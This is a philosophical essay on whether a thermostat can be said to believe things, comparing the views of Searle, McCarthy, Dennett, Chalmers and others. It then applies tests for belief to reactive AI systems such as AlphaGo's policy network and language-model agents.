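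|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of fit | Arguably: its makers meant the strip to match the room | Yes | Yes |
| Propositional content | Arguably, but it could as well be about the strip as the room | Probably, though it is hard to say exactly what | Probably, though it is hard to say exactly what |
| Conditions of satisfaction | Only once somebody has settled the content | Yes, at least roughly | Yes, at least roughly |
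| Can be strong or weak | No: the contact is open or closed | Yes: a dog may hesitate over a faint scent | Perhaps |
| Can be nervous, anxious or secure | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Can be dogmatic, rational or superstitious | No | Doubtful | No |

Having dogmatic or superstitious beliefs can't be a condition for having any beliefs at all. A baby has no such beliefs, yet Searle insists in his response to the commentators that a human infant has intentionality. He could answer that he requires only that such beliefs be possible, and that the baby will develop them later. But a dog may never develop them, and Searle thinks it completely natural to ascribe mental states to dogs.

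The requirement that beliefs can be strong or weak is fairer, but an engineer could easily meet it. Suppose a controller has five sensors around the room and sets the heater's power by how many of them read below 19°C. With one cold reading, it behaves as if it faintly suspected that the room was too cold, and with five, as if it were sure. Searle would still say that it believed nothing, since he thinks that even a robot with cameras, arms and legs would have no understanding if it had only a computer for a brain. So his denial that the thermostat has beliefs doesn't depend on its lack of strong and weak ones.

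Direction of fit, content and conditions of satisfaction are more important, because almost no one would call a state without them a belief. The thermostat has a version of all three if the purposes of its makers and owners count. Without those purposes it seems to have none, because nothing in the physics of the strip makes it wrong to bend near a candle. The list therefore gives Searle no independent argument, because whether the thermostat has these features depends on whether people's purposes are enough.

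### A strip and a furnace

Searle's remarks about thermostats come in the middle of his answer to what he calls the systems reply. According to this reply, the person in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules and paper does. Searle found it absurd that adding bits of paper, or water pipes in another version, to a person who understands no Chinese could produce a system that understands it.

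Donald Walter, a brain researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a thermostat to answer Searle. Neither a bimetallic strip nor a furnace can keep the temperature within limits by itself, so Walter pretended to find it absurd that the two could do it together. He then applied the same reasoning to Searle's eyesight. Searle isn't blind, even though neither of his retinas sees, nor do his optic nerves, nor would the visual part of his brain if it had no connection to the rest.

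Walter is right that a whole can do what none of its parts can. This matters for the thermostat because "hunk of metal on the wall" describes only one part of what keeps the room warm. If anything believes that the room is too cold, the best candidate may be the entire heating system. That would explain why McCarthy wanted to describe a thermostat with cut wires as a broken control system.

In an exchange with Dennett in the New York Review of Books (1982), Searle denied that he had ever argued from parts to wholes. He accepted that a system can have properties that its parts lack. His objection was that neither the person nor the whole system has any way of attaching meanings to the Chinese symbols. To illustrate this, he had imagined the person memorising all the rules and working outdoors, so that the system contained nothing outside the person. Walter's example rebuts the part-to-whole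 argument against thermostat beliefs, but it doesn't answer Searle's objection or give a good reason to think the thermostat has beliefs. A thermometer shows that a strip and a furnace together control the temperature, but no instrument shows that together they believe something.

### In the system or in the observer?

Searle says that if the line between the mental and the non-mental weren't in the systems themselves, any beholder could treat people as non-mental and hurricanes as mental. This creates a problem for the way McCarthy excludes light switches. If ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is useful for a child but not for an engineer, then whether it has beliefs seems to depend on who is looking at it. McCarthy could reply that only the usefulness of ascribing beliefs varies from person to person. But by 1983 he held that things have mental properties only in the sense that we can usefully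 ascribe them, which makes it hard to separate having beliefs from the usefulness of ascribing them.

The demand causes Dennett and Bennett much less trouble. Dennett regards it as an objective fact whether the intentional stance works on something, and Bennett's unity condition gives the same result whoever applies it. Bennett even agrees with Searle that the thermostat believes nothing, and he argues for this on the ground that a single simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

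Searle comes close to this argument when he explains why we find it natural to ascribe mental states to apes and dogs. He says we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. Neither reason applies to a thermostat, so Searle had grounds for what he treated as a starting fact, that a thermostat has no beliefs. Marshall, though, thought looking like us was a weak reason for crediting chimpanzees with minds.

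The two reasons could lead to different conclusions about a machine that behaved like us but had nothing like our brain. Searle accepts that a computer made of beer cans could in principle make a robot behave exactly like a person, but he says the robot might still have no mental states, because it might lack the brain's causal powers. In the 1982 exchange, Dennett asked what these powers could be if they made no difference to anything the body did or said. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed while working on different principles. Chalmers later complained in the New York Review of Books that Searle's claim is "true, but trivial", because the causal powers Searle requires for consciousness turn out to be the powers to produce consciousness.

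A heating system offers an everyday version of the locomotive example. A night porter could watch a thermometer and switch the furnace by the thermostat's rule. The furnace would run for the same hours with a thermostat in charge, yet the porter has beliefs about the room and the thermostat may have none. So, as Searle says, very different causes can produce the same control. But the porter would also notice a candle under the thermometer, answer questions about the room and complain about his working hours. We can explain how he differs from a thermostat without supposing any hidden powers. Searle needs those only for machines that behave much more like us.

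### Thirst, a lawn and a French sentence

It is plausible that we say thermostats perceive or believe things because we built them for our own purposes. That would explain why we say these things, but they could still be true. The explanation also leaves out cases that have nothing to do with tools. Nobody designed a cow's body, but it keeps its blood warm by feedback, and someone might say that it "thinks" the weather has turned cold.

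In his response to the commentators, Searle broadened the explanation by distinguishing two kinds of ascription. Some, such as "I am hungry", report actual mental states, while others are relative to an observer. For example, to say that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it's raining is really to say what people mean when they use it. He thought McCarthy had confused the two kinds. Twelve years later, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle used three sentences about thirst to distinguish three cases.

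"I am now thirsty" ascribes intrinsic intentionality. If it's true, the speaker has a feeling that involves a desire to drink, whatever anyone else says about it. "My lawn is thirsty" ascribes only as-if intentionality. The lawn is dry, which would make a person thirsty, but it has no intentionality of any kind. Saying that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty" ascribes derived intentionality. The words really do have a meaning, but they get it from the people who use them.

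Searle treats talk of his thermostat "perceiving" changes in temperature like talk of the thirsty lawn, as harmless if nobody takes it literally. But parts of the thermostat have derived intentionality, like the French sentence. The number 20 on the dial means 20°C as literally as a map represents California, and if the strip moves a pointer along a temperature scale, the pointer can literally give the wrong temperature. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which uses Searle's distinction to discuss language models, says that a device with an incorrect reading is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Somebody who thinks there is a dog in front of them when there isn't one is mistaken. Derived intentionality gives McCarthy little support, because a thermostat could literally represent the room without believing anything about it, just as a map of California has no beliefs about California.

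Searle argues that without a distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything in the universe would be mental. We can describe a falling stone as trying to reach the centre of the earth because it wants to be there, and water flowing downhill behaves as if it were calculating the slope and looking for the easiest route.

Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, remarks that he had composed and rebutted a version of this argument, the case of the lectern, a dozen years earlier. Ascribing a desire to the stone, like ascribing one to the lectern, adds nothing to what we can predict. So Dennett can deny that stones have minds without relying on Searle's distinction. He accepts that we can describe something as if it had beliefs when it has none, as the stone shows. But the example doesn't show that a system needs anything more to have beliefs when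 describing it that way helps us predict its behavior.

Searle's definition of intrinsic intentionality also gives little help in deciding which things have it. He simply stipulates that "intrinsic" means the real thing, as opposed to its mere appearance or to something that derives from other people's use. Calling a thermostat's intentionality only as-if therefore repeats the claim that it has no real beliefs, without giving a reason. Searle admits that grasshoppers and fleas may be marginal cases.

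Some researchers deliberately leave the question open. McGregor and colleagues, who call their programme "as-if agency", ask in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent. They think this is worth knowing even if sceptics are right that the thermostat lacks some important property.

### Could a thermostat's belief become conscious?

In the same book, Searle proposes a test for genuine mental states, the connection principle, that does not rely on the word "intrinsic" alone. Under this principle, an unconscious state is intentional only if it could in principle be conscious, even if something such as repression or brain damage prevents it.

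1. An intentional state always presents things in some ways and not in others, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O.
2. The man's behaviour can't settle which of these he wants, because whatever gets him water also gets him H₂O. Searle argues that a description of his neurons wouldn't amount to a fact about this either.
3. People still have beliefs when they are in a dreamless sleep. A sleeping man believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, although nothing is going on in his brain at the time except the activity of neurons.
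4. His belief can therefore keep its aspectual shape only because the state of his brain is capable of causing a conscious thought with that shape.

On Searle's account, a brain state that could never become a conscious thought isn't mental. His example is the insulation around nerve fibres, which may be essential to thinking but is not a thought. The thermostat's strip seems to belong in the same class. Nothing about the strip makes its state mean "the room is too cold" rather than "the strip has bent too far", and the thermostat has no conscious thoughts that could settle which it means.

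Dennett sees no good reason why a state must be connected to consciousness to present things in one way and not another. He asks us to imagine that neurophysiologists find three states in a spider's nervous system. One seems to represent where the fly is in the web, another the best route to it, and another the second-best route. According to Searle, a system is either conscious or not, and the researchers may say that the spider's states represent the fly only if the spider is conscious. Otherwise they are making a serious mistake. But Searle says he has no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails are conscious, and Dennett asks how the researchers are supposed to know whether they are making that mistake.

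This is a good objection in the spider's case but a weaker one in the thermostat's. If the spider takes the second-best route when something blocks the best one, its behaviour gives us a reason to say that one state is about the first route and another is about the second. A thermostat's behaviour gives us no comparable reason for deciding whether its state is about the room or the strip. So someone can reject Searle's link between belief and consciousness, keep his requirement that a belief present things in a particular way, and still agree with him that the thermostat has no beliefs.

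Whether a thermostat has experiences is a separate question, since something might conceivably feel warm without believing anything. Chalmers takes the possibility seriously in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. He argues that experience doesn't seem to require language or the ability to think about one's own mind, since dogs and cats presumably have experiences. The feature of human colour vision that seems to matter is that it makes distinctions and uses them to control behaviour, and a thermostat does that with hot and cold. He adds that even if a thermostat did have experiences, nothing about how it works would explain why. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* quotes *The Conscious Mind* (1996), in which Chalmers calls consciousness in thermostats "one reasonable way for things to go" but says that a thermostat will not think, so he doesn't support McCarthy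 here. The paper itself treats consciousness as an adaptation to the problems of living, which would count against thermostats. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, estimate how likely a system is to be conscious by combining evidence about it with different theories of consciousness. They test whether the method gives sensible answers by applying it to a human and a thermostat, so, like Searle, they assume we already know the answer for the thermostat.

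## Deciding whether "believes" is literal, minimal or metaphorical

Searle treats talk of what thermostats perceive as a metaphor, while McCarthy meant it literally when he said they have beliefs. To judge between them, we need to know when a word applies literally to a new kind of thing.

A bat's wing has no feathers, but it is literally a wing because it is a limb that keeps the animal in the air. The east wing of a hospital is also literally a wing, but in a different sense of the word, while a poet who gives time wings is using a metaphor. When we apply a word to a new case, we use it literally in its old sense if it refers to the same kind of thing as it does in familiar cases. A literal claim can still be false, as when someone mistakenly says that ostriches escape from lions by flying away.

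"Believes" is hard to classify because people disagree about which features of human belief are essential to believing and which are incidental. So people who agree about everything a thermostat does can still reach at least five verdicts on the sentence "The thermostat believes the room is too cold".

| Verdict | Is "believes" literal? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat is at the bottom of a single scale of believers | Yes | Yes, to a very slight degree |
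| Belief has a minimum, which the thermostat misses | Yes | No |
| The thermostat represents the temperature but believes nothing | Yes | No, though a similar sentence about representing may be |
| "Believes" expresses two concepts | Yes, with either concept | Perhaps with one, but not with the other |
| Beliefs are a useful fiction | No, even when we are talking about people | What it conveys about behaviour may be |

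### The bottom of one scale

A thermostat may have beliefs in the same sense as Sherlock Holmes, just as a speck of dust has weight in the same sense as an elephant, though nobody would call the thermostat a thinker or the dust heavy. Adam Toon's *Fictionalism and intentionality* quotes a 2009 passage in which Dennett describes a continuous range of cases from thermostats to Holmes. Dennett finds "no theoretically motivated threshold" in that range between literal belief and merely as-if belief.

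Some definitions of belief apply to the thermostat. *AI Wellbeing* discusses one by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. Wanting something means being inclined to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Believing something means being inclined to do what would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. When a child holds a candle under the thermostat, the thermostat shuts off the furnace. This would bring the room closer to 20°C if the room were too hot, so by this definition the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C and falsely believes that it is too hot. But its behaviour fits the definition equally well if it wants the strip to be at 20°C and truly believes that the strip is too hot. Because each half of the definition depends on the other, we can ascribe a different belief and desire to the thermostat and still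 account for the same behaviour.

The comparison with weight also assumes that belief is a single quantity. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), which is mainly about chatbots, recommends treating belief as continuous but varying along several dimensions. A thermostat might then score higher than a person on one dimension, such as the accuracy of its readings, and zero on another, such as drawing conclusions. We could still compare the two, but it would no longer be clear what the bottom of the scale was.

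Dennett's remark doesn't quite support McCarthy either. If no principled threshold separates literal beliefs from as-if ones, Dennett can refuse to call the thermostat's belief a mere metaphor, but he has no better reason to insist that it is literal.

### Flies that decide and neurons that predict

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor defends a literal reading of biologists' and neuroscientists' statements that fruit flies decide, plants choose, bacteria cooperate and neurons predict. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers whether such statements are nonsense, metaphors, technical uses with a new meaning, or literal uses that refer to the same capacities as when we talk about people. She rejects the first three and concludes that the statements are literal. She thinks that those who call them metaphors assume what they have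 to prove, that the words properly belong to people.

In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor treats the technical reading as the strongest rival to her own. On this reading, "decides" refers to something different when applied to a fly, perhaps just a pattern of behaviour or a weaker version of human deciding. But fruit flies behave in ways that fit a mathematical model of decision-making, and she sees no reason to give the word a lesser meaning for them unless we have already made humans the standard. We don't make humans the standard for vision. A mantis shrimp's eyes work very differently from ours, yet nobody concludes that it sees only in a weaker sense.

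If Figdor is right, McCarthy's sentence may well be literal, but it could still be false. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor allows that all the new uses might be false and that only humans might have psychological properties. She claims only that the scientists are making genuine statements about the same psychological properties. She also says that limiting these words to living things reflects the present evidence, not the words' meaning, and that advances in artificial intelligence may soon remove the limit.

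For thermostats, we lack the kind of evidence that makes her examples persuasive. Biologists began to describe flies as making decisions partly because models of decision-making helped them study flies. But engineers can model a thermostat completely with a set point, an error and two switching temperatures, without using the word "belief".

Her argument by elimination also has a gap. The reviewer points out that an animal's capacity might differ from ours without being a lesser version of it. Some people can find their way by echoes, for example, but not in the way bats do. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, turns her own charge against her, objecting that her defence assumes an answer to the question of how far psychological words properly extend.

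### A minimum that the thermostat misses

Someone can agree that "believes" is literal and still hold that a thermostat doesn't do enough to count as having beliefs. Bennett's unity condition is one minimum requirement for having them. Other requirements come from interpretationism. Pure interpretationism holds that being interpretable as a believer is enough, but what the philosopher William Child, cited in *AI Wellbeing*, calls supplemented interpretationism adds further conditions.

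We can interpret an ordinary mercury thermometer in a room at 20°C as believing that the room is at 20°C and wanting to show people the temperature. It does exactly what a rational agent with that belief and desire would do. A pure interpretationist who places no limits on interpretation must therefore accept that the thermometer has both. The same goes for the thermostat, which also regulates the temperature.

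*AI Wellbeing* attributes to Dennett the further condition that talk of beliefs must explain a thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. The thermometer fails this condition because the expansion of mercury explains everything it shows. The thermostat fails too, since its design explains when the furnace starts and stops. This is the stronger form of Dennett's thesis, and it excludes the thermostats he likes to include.

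A minimum standard for belief keeps the word "believes" informative. If something needs more than a plain rule to qualify, then when we learn that it has beliefs, we also learn that a plain rule won't be enough to understand it. But it is hard to decide where to set the minimum. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, a list of reactions was the shorter description of a controller with four sensors, while a goal was the shorter description of one with six. If belief begins between them, adding two sensors could turn a machine without beliefs into one that has them, and Dennett denies that there is any such magic moment.

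On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account, as *AI Wellbeing* describes it, a believer is disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and something with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case. A machine that felt nothing could still be a borderline believer if it acted and reasoned in the right ways. A thermostat does one of the things that someone who thought the room was cold might do, but it hardly counts even as a borderline case, because it draws no conclusions and presumably has no feelings about the cold.

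### Representation without belief

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) takes a position between McCarthy's and Searle's. He writes that a thermostat may not have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, but plausibly has a representation, such as that the temperature is now 60°F, and a goal, such as that it be 70°F. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. They also include a mouse's internal map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate even though it isn't structured like a sentence.

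Chalmers has a practical reason for the new term. Beliefs are usually understood as mental states, so saying that a machine has beliefs implies that it has a mind, which is highly controversial. Saying that it has a model or a goal is somewhat less controversial. Schwitzgebel has coined "belief*" for a similar purpose, so that we can describe what a machine takes to be the case without first deciding whether it is conscious. Chalmers expects researchers to keep refining such categories and thinks they may arrive at something more precise than either beliefs or models.

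This verdict fits the earlier checks because "represents" describes the strip's links with the temperature and the furnace without implying that the thermostat can reason, doubt or change its mind. Even Searle could accept the word as a description of derived intentionality.

But changing the verb doesn't settle what the state is about. "The temperature is now 60 degrees" leaves out what has that temperature, so the candle raises the same problem for representations as for beliefs. Chalmers acknowledges that defining the conditions for these attitudes precisely takes work.

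McCarthy might also object that Chalmers accepts his view under a different name. McCarthy's minimal belief was already a state that could be true or false and that led to suitable action, and he never said that it involved doubts or inferences. Someone who insists on "representation" therefore has to say what a belief has that a representation with a goal lacks. Bennett could answer that a belief lets its owner pursue a goal in many different ways, and Searle that a belief has its content in its own right. A machine might meet Bennett's condition without meeting Searle's.

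### Two concepts under one word

Perhaps McCarthy and Searle mean different things by "belief". McCarthy reduces the concept to a few features that a thermostat can have, while Searle keeps all the features that go together in human beliefs. If we distinguished "simple beliefs" from "human-like beliefs", they could agree that the thermostat has only simple ones.

Everyday language may already contain a similar distinction. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, describe a politician, Michael, who can explain exactly why it is good to help the poor but does nothing to support an aid bill when it comes to a vote. They feel torn about whether Michael believes the bill is important, and suggest that he has a thin belief, which requires only that he represent something as true and store it as information. A thick belief requires more, such as liking the idea, openly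 agreeing with it or acting to promote it. A nervous or dogmatic belief, like those on Searle's list, is clearly more than a thin one.

Buckwalter and colleagues had people in mind, and they describe even a thin belief as taking something to be true. The thick and thin senses are also closer to each other than the senses of "wing" in "a bat's wing" and "a hospital's wing", since everyone who has a thick belief also has the thin one. A thermostat might seem to have thin beliefs, but separating the two senses doesn't settle whether the bending of a metal strip amounts to taking anything to be true.

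Two labels would also fail to end the dispute because people rely on a familiar word to know what else to expect. Suppose a company sells an alarm that "believes" its owner has fallen downstairs. If a neighbour believed this, we would expect her to ask whether the owner was hurt, and to change her mind if she found the owner making tea. If "believes" means only that some state of the alarm usually changes when its owner falls, we can expect neither from the alarm. The company may define the word however it likes, but customers who are used to applying it to people will expect too much.

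People can remember, infer, doubt and correct themselves, so we rarely need to ask which of these abilities belief requires. But an engineer can build a machine that has only one of them. McCarthy and Searle could agree on how to use the word "believes" and still disagree about whether a machine with only simple beliefs, however many, could reason as a person does.

### A useful fiction

Toon agrees with Searle that talk of a thermostat's beliefs is metaphorical, but he thinks talk of our own beliefs is metaphorical too. In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), he defends mental fictionalism, the view that people don't really have representations inside their heads, although it is useful to talk as if they did.

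When we say that Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03, according to Toon, we are pretending that Tom has an inner notebook with the time written in it. In doing so we assert something about his behaviour, for example that he will hurry if he sees that it is 12.02, and that he will answer "12.03" if someone asks when the train leaves. If he strolls off to the waiting room instead of hurrying, what we said was false. Toon therefore accepts that people have beliefs, in the sense that their behaviour follows such patterns, but denies that these beliefs are representations in the head.

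A metaphor can be more or less apt. Toon says it is useful to treat a lost dog as if it had its address written down, because this lets us predict where it will turn up, even though the dog can't tell anyone the address. A thermostat's imagined notebook would hold only one short entry. The entry "too cold" is apt because the furnace starts. The metaphor fails in almost every other way, since the thermostat can't read the entry out, cross it out after noticing a candle, or combine it with another entry.

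Toon calls inner representations a fiction because he thinks our ordinary concept of representation applies to public things such as maps and sentences, which represent by social convention, and nothing inside a head does that. The numbers on a thermostat's dial are also public and conventional. Oddly, then, the thermostat has a literal representation of 20°C on its front, while the person who set it has none in his head, even though the notebook metaphor suits the person far better.

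Critics object that fictionalism undermines itself, because pretending seems to require mental states such as imagining. Toon replies that pretence is a public activity with rules. An actor at the end of a long tour may spend the whole scene thinking about his weekend, but he is still pretending to be a police inspector. This reply requires an account of how words get their meaning from social practices rather than from thoughts. In an interview with Mölder (2023), *Inner World as a Useful Fiction*, Toon said the disadvantage he felt most strongly was having to rely on such substantive claims in other areas of philosophy.

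Even if the reply works, fictionalism doesn't help Searle much. If "believes" is a metaphor even when applied to people, calling it a metaphor doesn't distinguish thermostats from people. Toon would have to distinguish them by how well the metaphor fits, and he agrees with Dennett that fit is a matter of degree.

### What ordinary speakers say

Because "believes" is an everyday word, psychologists and philosophers have asked people how they use it. In the most recent of these experiments, *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to 67 Swedish speakers and analysed the answers of 66. Participants chose the statement closest to their view, first about today's robots and then about robots in principle, including future ones.

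| | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They lack, or cannot have, genuine thoughts and intentions | 71.2% | 51.5% |
| I don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 4.5% | 18.2% |

The participants then considered 15 claims about minds, such as that insects can think and that thinking requires a nervous system, and chose again for robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before. Thellman and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were reporting settled beliefs and not just going along with an idea. The study was a small pilot with a convenience sample, and it asked about "thoughts and intentions" in general. Someone who denies that a robot has thoughts might still say that it believes the door is shut. The few participants who said that today's robots have thoughts stressed that the answer depends on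 how one defines thinking.

In an older experiment on belief itself, Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, used stories about a cash register, God and a border collie called Cassie, who barks four times when asked what two plus two is. According to Buckwalter and colleagues, 28% of participants said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but doesn't believe it. Of those who said that she knows it, 53% did not say that she believes it. Murray and colleagues suggest this is because belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent. That would fit the way people talk about machines, since they readily say that an automatic door knows when to open but seldom that it believes somebody is coming.

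Small changes in wording can have a large effect on the answers. In an experiment by Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, a student called Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times. In the exam she panics, thinks she is guessing and writes the correct year. When asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% of one group said yes, but only 37% of a second group said she believed it. When David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer explained in brackets that "believe" could mean still holding the information in her mind, even if she couldn't reach it, roughly 60% said she both knew and believed it. A similar explanation might also change people's answers about thermostats.

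People also say things about machines that they don't mean literally. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls such ascriptions ironic, and contrasts them with those that a speaker would sincerely stand by if asked. One of Kempton's householders described the thermostat as "feeling it is too cold", and an interviewer would have had to ask a second question to find out whether the householder sincerely meant it. Datteri (2025) quotes Thellman and Ziemke's remark that there is no evidence that thinking the mental states are real makes people any better or worse at predicting the behaviour of robots, thermostats or other people. Datteri argues that attributing a belief to a robot means thinking that it really has one. Someone who only finds the idea useful has accepted it as a working assumption, as one might accept a premise for the sake of argument.

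We can learn from usage what people mean by "believes" and whether they would stand by it. If nearly everyone who spoke of a thermostat's beliefs took it back when questioned, that would count against the claim that the ordinary concept plainly covers thermostats, but it would not show that thermostats have no beliefs. Many people used to call whales fish and meant it, and they changed their usage because of what zoologists discovered about whales. We have no comparable discovery left to make about thermostats, so a change in usage would have to come from a better theory of belief.

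It is also hard to ask people about belief without assuming part of a theory. Thellman and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no question gives people who are unsure no way to say so, while a graded scale treats having a mind as a matter of degree. A researcher who asked householders to rate how much their thermostat believes, from one to five, would already be assuming Dennett's view that belief comes in degrees.

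## Applying the same checks to reactive AI systems

A reactive system's output depends only on its present input, or on that and very little memory. Thermostats are reactive, and so are many AI systems. Examples include an automation rule that closes the blinds whenever a light sensor passes a certain level, a simple robot that turns left whenever its bumper touches a wall, and a neural network that chooses a move in a board game from the position alone. Reactive systems can be complex. The blinds may follow one line of code while the network contains millions of numbers, but neither system keeps a record of what it has done.

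### Where a language-model agent keeps its memory

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a standard model's weights retain nothing from one conversation to the next. The network by itself is therefore reactive, although its input may be as long as a book.

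A language-model agent consists of this network and a program that runs it repeatedly. The program carries out any commands in the network's output, adds the output to the text the network will receive next, and saves notes in files. What the agent does at its hundredth step can therefore depend on a plan from its first step and on every error since. As with Abel and colleagues' thermostat, whether the agent is reactive depends on where we say the system ends. The network is reactive only when considered without its record, and people who give an agent a job are dealing with both.

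The record matters most in long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. An agent that immediately forgot each failed repair would have a very short time horizon for fixing software.

### Four systems and five checks

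The table applies the earlier checks to two heating controllers, a game-playing network and a language-model agent. The controller that adds up its errors stores only one number, so it still counts as reactive.

| Check | On/off thermostat | Controller that adds up errors | AlphaGo's policy network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we write its beliefs down? | Yes, in two or three sentences | Yes, in one sentence about the heat the room needs | We can write down a goal, but its beliefs are guesswork | Yes, and its record already contains many sentences |
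| Do they predict better than a device description? | Not for anyone who knows the rule | No | The goal does, for any number of games we are likely to watch | Degrees of belief predict capable models' answers well |
| Is their content specific? | No: room, strip or water tank | No: weather or heat loss | It fits the structure of Go, but not stones in particular | Often, if the agent has several ways to check a fact |
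| Can they be false? | Only if its makers' purposes count | Only if its makers' purposes count | Perhaps, but a false belief is hard to tell from a bad move | Yes |
| Do they combine with other beliefs? | No | No | Perhaps within one position | Yes, but unreliably |

The second controller does little better than the first, because its stored total only sets the heater's power. The total can't combine with a second belief, for example that the guests will leave at ten, to make the controller prepare for a colder room.

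### A network that "wants to win"

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, each trying to control more of the board. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. One network, the policy network, assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games of self-play. We can leave out the search and play the move that the network rates highest. Even without search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best existing programs, which simulated thousands of random games.

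Orseau and colleagues use this network to show that there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward an entirely reactive system. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The goal "it wants to win at the game of go" is much shorter, even with the rules of the game included. The thermostat's rule and goal, by contrast, were about equally long.

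The two descriptions of AlphaGo also predict different amounts, as a calculation with invented round figures shows. Suppose the network has four million weights of 16 bits each and always plays its favourite move. The list of weights takes 64 million bits and predicts every move exactly. Suppose the rules of Go and the goal take 10,000 bits. A strong player who knows only the goal might narrow each choice to four equally likely moves, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty per move. If the network makes 100 moves in a game, the totals are:

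| Games observed | Goal, plus the uncertainty it leaves | List of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,200 bits | 64 million bits |
| 10,000 | About 2 million bits | 64 million bits |
| 320,000 | About 64 million bits | 64 million bits |
| 1 million | About 200 million bits | 64 million bits |

For any number of games a person could watch, the goal is a much better description. After about 320,000 games, the weights become the better description because they also capture the network's habits and mistakes. But the network itself doesn't change at that point. If it had beliefs during the first game, it would still have them during the millionth, so the score can't directly measure whether it has any.

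The figures also depend on the observer playing well. A beginner who knows that the network's goal is to win can predict that it will beat other beginners, but can predict few of its moves. Orseau and colleagues' method has the same requirement, because it must work out the best actions for a goal before testing whether a system takes them, and nobody can work these out exactly for Go.

### A believer, or only hard to describe?

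The trained network's moves tend to win games, and this pattern justifies saying that it wants to win. We could read its four million weights for years without noticing the pattern, but the difficulty of following the weights doesn't itself justify mentioning a goal. If somebody set the weights of an identical network at random, they would be just as hard to follow, and saying that the network wanted to win wouldn't help us predict its moves.

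This also suggests that the network does better than the thermostat on Bennett's unity condition. Bennett allows inputs of one sensory kind to vary in only a few respects, and a Go position can vary at 361 points. The positions in which a given move helps to win therefore do not form a sensory kind, just as the different pieces of evidence that there is food nearby do not. So a single mechanistic generalisation does not seem to cover the network's behaviour, even though all its inputs are board positions and all its outputs are moves.

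A short goal isn't always enough to justify ascribing beliefs to a system. A printed card could list a perfect reply to each of the roughly 4,500 positions in noughts and crosses where somebody still has to move. The list would take about 14,000 bits, far more than the goal "never lose at noughts and crosses". By this calculation, the card with a person following it looks like an agent, but few people would say that the card believes anything.

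*AI Wellbeing* offers a way to exclude the card. However complex a marionette's behaviour is, we explain each thing it does by the puppeteer's thoughts about that behaviour. The paper suggests that something has beliefs of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to anyone's thoughts about that behaviour. The card fails this test because whoever wrote it thought about each reply. Nobody at DeepMind decided what the network should do in each position, so it passes. But the card would also pass if a computer had filled it in by working through every possible game, even though the replies would be exactly the same.

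Even if the network has the goal of winning, it is less clear what it believes, and the goal alone is no reason to ascribe a particular belief to it. Both players can see the whole board in Go, so the network's beliefs would need to be about consequences, for example that a group of its stones in the corner is safe. Suppose it leaves that group undefended and loses it. We could say that it falsely believed the group was safe, or only that it gave the right move too low a probability. We would have more reason to prefer the first description if the same mistake appeared elsewhere. For example, the network might also fail to attack when its opponent has an identical group, or judge a fight in the centre as though the corner stones could help. If a single internal state caused all these mistakes, we would have a reason to call that state a belief about the group.

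It is unclear whether the network's goal is to win or to imitate experts, because DeepMind trained it first to imitate and then to win. The two goals recommend similar moves in most positions, so to separate them we would need positions in which experts usually choose a losing move. The content is also not specific to stones. If another game had the same rules but used coloured counties on a map, the network could play it unchanged. The content is therefore tied only to a structure, though a much more specific one than the thermostat's "the A is too F".

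The network is hard to describe, and ascribing a goal to it also picks out a real pattern, which satisfies the stronger form of Dennett's thesis. However, we have much better grounds for ascribing that goal than for ascribing any particular belief.

### Agents that write their beliefs down

*AI Wellbeing* considers which existing systems have beliefs and desires according to the main philosophical theories. Under two of these theories, Stalnaker's and Ruth Barcan Marcus's, even a simple reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns from rewards) could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. AlphaGo's network passes this test when the position on the board changes, but a thermostat also passes when the temperature changes, so the test doesn't give the network a stronger claim to beliefs than the thermostat.

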